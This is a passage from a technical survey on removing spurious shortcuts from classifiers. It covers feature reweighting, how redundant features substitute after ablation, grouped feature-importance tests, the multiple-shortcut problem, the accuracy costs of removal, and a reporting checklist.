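Real datasets are too small for this kind of reweighting. The *effective sample size*, (Σw_i)²/Σw_i², is a common measure of how much data remains after weighting, and it equals the number of examples when all the weights are the same. Weighting the Waterbirds training set to make bird and background independent, while keeping each as common as before, would count each of the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land about 15 times and reduce the effective sample size from 4,795 to about 1,190. That accounts for only one pair of features. A ResNet-50 has about two million pairs of deep features, and there are only 4,795 weights to adjust.

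*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) uses sparsity to relax the requirement. It proves that if the weighted data satisfy the irrepresentable condition, the lasso selects the right variables with a probability that approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. The correlations between core and unstable features then need only be small enough to satisfy that condition, not zero. In Zhao and Yu's example, where the irrelevant feature had a sum of 4/3, reducing its correlations with the relevant features by a little more than a quarter would bring the sum below 1.

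The algorithm alternates between weighting and selection:

1. Learn weights that reduce the correlations between all pairs of features.
2. Fit a sparse model to the weighted data. It gives each feature j a probability μ_j of selection, with a penalty on the expected number of selected features instead of an L1 penalty.
3. Multiply the covariance of features i and j in step 1 by 1 − μ_i·μ_j, so that pairs which both seem to be core no longer need decorrelating.
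4. Repeat, then keep the features whose probability exceeds a threshold and fit the final model to them.

Step 3 preserves the effective sample size, because core features often correlate strongly with each other and removing those correlations wastes data. In small samples, plain decorrelation cut the effective sample size to as little as a tenth of the original.

In the simulations below, the core features had correlations of 0.9 with each other. Each model was tested in environments where the unstable features had different links to the label, including reversed ones. The figures are average prediction errors.

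| Method | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 | 0.428 |
| Sparse selection only | 0.498 | 0.471 |
| Decorrelation only | 0.586 | 0.421 |
| Both, one round | 0.374 | 0.380 |
| Both, repeated | 0.356 | 0.357 |

Sparse selection alone did worse than least squares, and decorrelation alone did much worse with 1,000 examples, but combining the two did better than least squares or either method alone. In a nonlinear version with 25,000 examples, sparse selection alone reduced the error from 0.249 to 0.176, and the combination reduced it to 0.126. Using real house prices, Yu and colleagues trained on houses from one construction period and tested on houses from five others. The combined method had the lowest error in four of the five.

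The feedback in step 3 could also make a first-round mistake permanent. If the first round gives both a shortcut and a core feature a high probability, the next round stops decorrelating them.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, criticise the repeated rounds as slow and propose a faster way to stabilise the weights, which is to learn them several times from different random starting points and average the results. They prove that, for a strict version of the decorrelation objective, an average of solutions is also a solution. Averaging makes the weights more even, which raises the effective sample size. It reduces the variance due to the random start but not the bias of the method. Their proof that there are many solutions to average requires more than p(p + 1)/2 + 1 examples for p features. This threshold is 466 for 30 features and about 2.1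 million for a full ResNet-50 last layer, so this method too is for short lists of features.

More data does not remove these methods' need to assume that the relationship between the label and the full set of features stays the same, and that unstable features add nothing once the core features are known. The 95% shortcut violates this assumption because it adds information about the training labels beyond what the core feature provides. If we weight the images so that the shortcut is uncorrelated with the 90% core feature, their unpenalised coefficients are still 0.67 and 0.32. An L1 fit does even worse than before, dropping the core feature at λ = 0.32 instead of 0.54, because the core feature's correlation with the label no longer includes the part it shared with the shortcut. Group balancing succeeds here because it removes the correlation between the shortcut and the label, whereas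 decorrelation removes only the correlations among the features.

Decorrelation also can't separate a shortcut from the core feature if the two are equal in every example, because their correlation is then 1 however the examples are weighted.

### Requirements of each method

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | A few hundred held-out examples with shortcut labels | The extractor has learned the core feature, and the labels cover every important shortcut | A new last layer, sparse only with a suitable solver |
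| Environment invariant least squares | Two or more environments with clearly different shortcuts | The core variables relate to the label in the same way everywhere | A set of variables and their coefficients |
| Sparse IRM | Two or more environments and a limit on the number of weights | The same, and a limit that leaves room for the core features | A sparse network |
| Exemptions, EYE and causal-effect penalties | A list of core features, or estimates of causal effects | The list or the estimates don't come from the biased data alone | Coefficients that favour the listed features |
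| Sparse Variable Independence | One dataset in which the features sometimes disagree | The shortcut adds nothing once the core features are known | A list of variables and a model refitted to them |

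## Checking that a shortcut has been removed

A classifier may still rely on a shortcut after the last layer's coefficient for one deep feature is set to zero, because another feature may carry the same signal. Sparse fits make this easy to miss, since they often use only one of several similar features.

### How a substitute takes over

Suppose the core feature matches the label in 90% of images and the shortcut matches it in 95%. Suppose also that two deep features, A and B, both detect the shortcut and have the same value in every training image. At λ = 0.2, the L1 fit gives the core feature a coefficient of 0.20 and the two shortcut features coefficients that sum to 0.56. Coordinate descent assigns the entire 0.56 to whichever shortcut feature comes first in the file, say A.

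| Classifier | Core | A | B | Mean squared error | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.19 | 95% | 0% |
| Set A to zero, no refit | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 90% | 90% |
| Delete A and refit | 0.20 | – | 0.56 | 0.19 | 95% | 0% |
| Delete B and refit | 0.20 | 0.56 | – | 0.19 | 95% | 0% |
| Delete A and B and refit | 0.60 | – | – | 0.40 | 90% | 90% |

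Setting A to zero works as long as nobody retrains the classifier. If someone does, B gets the coefficient A had, and every prediction is the same as it was before A was set to zero.

A solver that splits the weight evenly would give A and B 0.28 each. Setting either one to zero changes no predictions, because the other's 0.28 still outweighs the core feature's 0.20. A developer who ablates one feature at a time and counts changed predictions would conclude that neither matters.

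Statisticians call the rise in error after deleting a feature and refitting its leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance. Here it is 0 for A, 0 for B, 0.04 for the core feature and 0.21 for A and B together. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give a formula for an unpenalised linear model:

LOCO importance of feature j = b_j² · E[(x_j − x̂_j)²],

where x̂_j is the best prediction of x_j from the other features. For an exact copy the second factor is zero, however large the coefficient. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over many subsets of features, don't solve the problem either. They divide the importance among the copies, so each of 20 copies of a strong shortcut would look minor.

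A feature with a LOCO importance of zero is therefore redundant, but the classifier may still use it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) states that, for the best possible model under cross-entropy loss, the importance is zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. In simulations, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that measures based on refitting fell as two features became more correlated, while measures that shuffled a feature and reused the old model did not. A developer needs both kinds of measure, because ablation without refitting shows how much the current classifier uses a feature, and refitting shows whether other features could replace it.

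### Testing a group of features

Testing A and B together avoids the problem. The full procedure is:

1. Group the features that can stand in for one another, starting with clusters of correlated features. Delete the group, refit, and look at which features gain weight. If any of them respond to the shortcut, add them to the group and repeat.
2. Set the whole group to its average value in the existing classifier, and measure the change in scores and accuracy.
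3. Delete the group, refit the last layer on the original training data, and measure again.
4. Test the refitted classifier on inputs in which the shortcut has changed.

The search in step 1 has to go beyond pairwise correlations because several features that each correlate weakly with the shortcut can together reproduce it. For step 3, *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) defines a suitable measure, the increase in expected loss after dropping a group of features and refitting the model. It recommends averaging this measure over several splits of the data.

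Step 3 should use the biased training data, even if the developer plans to deploy a classifier fitted to balanced data. That classifier wouldn't use a leftover copy of the shortcut, so the developer wouldn't learn it was there. SHIFT with retraining passed this harder test on the biased biographies.

In step 4, the edit has to change everything that A and B respond to, and someone has to check that it did. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) used an automatic image editor to change suspected shortcuts and a second model to approve the results, but only 14–43% of the approved edits changed the background. If the edits fail, stable predictions are not evidence that the shortcut has been removed.

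The results of steps 2 to 4 suggest different explanations:

| Ordinary accuracy after ablating the group | Ordinary accuracy after refitting | Predictions when the shortcut changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Recovers | Change | A substitute for the shortcut has taken over |
| Falls | Recovers | Stay the same | Core features have replaced the group |
| Falls | Stays lower | Stay the same | The shortcut is gone, possibly along with some core signal |
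| Falls | Stays lower | Change | The group held only part of the shortcut, or mostly core signal |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Change | The group missed the features that carry the shortcut |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Stay the same | The classifier depended little on this shortcut |

Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish a new shortcut from a recovery based on core features. Only the changed inputs can.

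### Networks with several shortcuts

When one shortcut is removed, a model can substitute another that isn't a copy of it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars in which each image shows a car, a background and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars. The background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of training images, independently of each other.

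They then gave several methods the labels for only one of the two shortcuts. The last three columns show the change from ordinary accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Shortcut labels | Ordinary accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
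| Deep feature reweighting | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Training on equal-sized groups | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Training on equal-sized groups | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Training on equal-sized groups | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Whenever a method used labels for one shortcut, its accuracy fell further when the other shortcut was unusual. The effect was smallest for deep feature reweighting, the method closest to a sparse refit, and its 2.4-point change for unusual objects could be noise. For the methods that retrain the whole network, the effect is too large to dismiss as noise.

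Li and colleagues also found a natural example in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons have a watermark. Adding a watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points with ordinary training and by 36 points after training against the texture shortcut. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images, which is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results.

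Alavi's later analysis shows that a wider accuracy gap doesn't always mean greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. In a linear classifier whose features make independent errors, a feature that is right with probability p contributes log(p/(1 − p)) to the score for the correct label, with a minus sign when it is wrong. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. When only the background is misleading, the total is

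2.2 − 2.9 + 2.2 = 1.5,

so the classifier is right. If the developer neutralises the watermark, the total falls to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 and the classifier is wrong, although the weight on the background hasn't changed. The watermark had been hiding the problem. When both shortcuts mislead, the total rises from −2.9 to −0.7, and Alavi proves that in this model neutralising more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy.

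Alavi's experiment with birds, backgrounds and watermarks fits the analysis. Neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with unusual backgrounds from 91.9% to 86.2%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Neutralising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The same loss of support may explain part of the UrbanCars result, because the two shortcuts in UrbanCars are also independent within each class. With A and B, by contrast, the weight does move.

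Alavi also tested a network with eight shortcuts. A search that counted changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs, because the other seven shortcuts kept the prediction the same when one was changed. A search based on changes in the score found all eight.

### Ablating a single latent

An SAE can also spread one cue over several latents. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a classifier to recognise 70 aircraft families and trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the classifier's last feature stage. For eight latents with a recognisable theme, such as landing gear or cabin windows, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated each one most.

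| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's score | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Set the latent to zero across the image | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random latent to zero across the image | 0.00 | 0% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.07 | 4.5% |

The blurring results suggest that the classifier does use landing gear, which a developer who saw only the first row might miss. But they don't prove that other latents carry the same cue, because a blurred area covers up to nine of the 49 positions in the feature map and so removes much more than one aircraft part. The random latents are also a weak control, since most latents are inactive on any given image and setting an inactive latent to zero does nothing. Sharma leaves the decisive experiment, ablating groups of related latents, to future work. The eight latents mostly detect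 parts of the aircraft, so the study concerns how networks store evidence in general rather than shortcuts in particular.

### Suppressing features during retraining

*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) combines ablation and refitting without needing group labels. For each class, the method compares a deep feature's median activation on misclassified images with its median on correctly classified ones. If the median is higher on the misclassified images, the method sets the feature to zero for every class and retrains the last layer. It then repeats the search, which can catch features that the retrained layer uses in place of the removed ones.

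The table gives worst-group accuracy. All the retrained versions used class-balanced training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Retraining without suppression | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Suppressing features found on training data | 78.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 80.0% |
| Suppressing features found on held-out data | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |

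Suppression added about 29 points on CelebA but less than one on CivilComments, where retraining alone produced nearly all of the gain. Without the second row, a reader would credit suppression with the whole gain. As with deep feature reweighting, held-out data worked better than training data.

Scaling down the flagged features wasn't enough. In a version of the CelebA experiment that retrained on validation data, worst-group accuracy was 87.3% when Zheng and colleagues set the features to zero, 71.5% when they multiplied them by 0.2, and 73.0% when they left them unchanged. A last layer can undo a factor of 0.2 by making its coefficients on those features five times larger.

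Even these gains don't show that the shortcut is gone, because worst-group accuracy can rise while the classifier still uses it. In the linear model that Zheng and colleagues analyse, their method improves the weight on the core features but leaves the overall weight on the shortcut unchanged.

### Removing too much

Removing a shortcut can also remove useful evidence. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) examined 324 ImageNet classes with both core and spurious features. For each class, they compared images the network wrongly assigned to the class with images it assigned there correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, so the spurious features seemed to cause mistakes. In 17 classes, the pattern was reversed, so the spurious features seemed to prevent mistakes.

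The network recognised a matchstick from its flame when most of the stick was outside the picture, but it mistook a fireboat for an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. This evidence comes from comparing activations without ablations, so it is only suggestive. "Spurious" here means that a feature isn't part of the object, so a spurious feature such as a flame may still be a reliable sign of a matchstick wherever people use the classifier.

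A shortcut for one class can also be a core feature for another, like the flower feature that is spurious for "monarch butterfly" and core for "daisy". Setting that feature to zero for every class, as NeuronTune does with flagged features, would make the classifier worse at recognizing daisies. A safer fix is to set only the feature's coefficient for "monarch butterfly" to zero.

Removing a shortcut can hurt even when it adds no information beyond the core features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give an example with one training image and two core features, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. The label is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the shortcut is s = z₁ + 2z₂. Among the fits that match this image, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients is

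- 2z₁ without the shortcut, which ignores z₂;
- z₁ + s with the shortcut, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ and is exactly right.

If the shortcut were z₁ − 2z₂, the second fit would be worse than the first. The effect of removal therefore depends on directions that the training data don't cover, and can differ between groups. On CelebA, Khani and Liang also found that removing hair colour from a lipstick classifier made it less robust to changes in earrings.

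To measure the damage, a developer needs held-out data with the same proportions as the training data, and should run the old and new classifiers on the same N images. If w images go from right to wrong and r go from wrong to right, then

loss of accuracy = (w − r)/N, with a standard error of about √(w + r)/N.

With 1,000 images, w = 40 and r = 10, the loss is 3 points with a standard error of 0.7.

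Some loss of ordinary accuracy is normal when a shortcut is successfully removed, as in the example with A and B, where it falls from 95% to 90%. A fall in accuracy on images where the shortcut used to mislead the classifier is a better sign of lost core signal. Core signal can be lost even when the gaps between groups are small. In the last row of the UrbanCars table, the gaps almost disappeared, but ordinary accuracy fell to 71.1%, probably because cutting every group to the size of the rarest one left very little training data.

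A network can rely less on a shortcut without losing accuracy. Singla and colleagues trained networks on images with noise added outside the object and penalized sensitivity to those regions. Accuracy on images with such noise rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 75%.

### Checklist

**Data to hold back**

- Use different images to find the shortcut, to choose the settings and to run the final test. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, similarly divides its data into separate discovery and validation sets.
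- Include every combination of label and shortcut in the final test. With 200 images in a combination and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about two points.
- Keep one source of data, such as an extra hospital, out of the whole process. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing those can push it towards unknown ones.

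**Seeds and subsamples**

- Train the network with at least five seeds if the budget allows.
- Refit the last layer on about 100 random half-samples, shuffling the order of the features each time.
- Repeat any SAE ablation in several dictionaries.

**What to report**

- The features in the group and how the developer chose them.
- Changes in scores as well as in predictions, before and after refitting.
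- The same measurements for a random group of equally active features, and for a refit that removes nothing.
- Accuracy for every class and every combination of label and shortcut, along with ordinary accuracy.
- The spread across seeds and subsamples, including the worst run.
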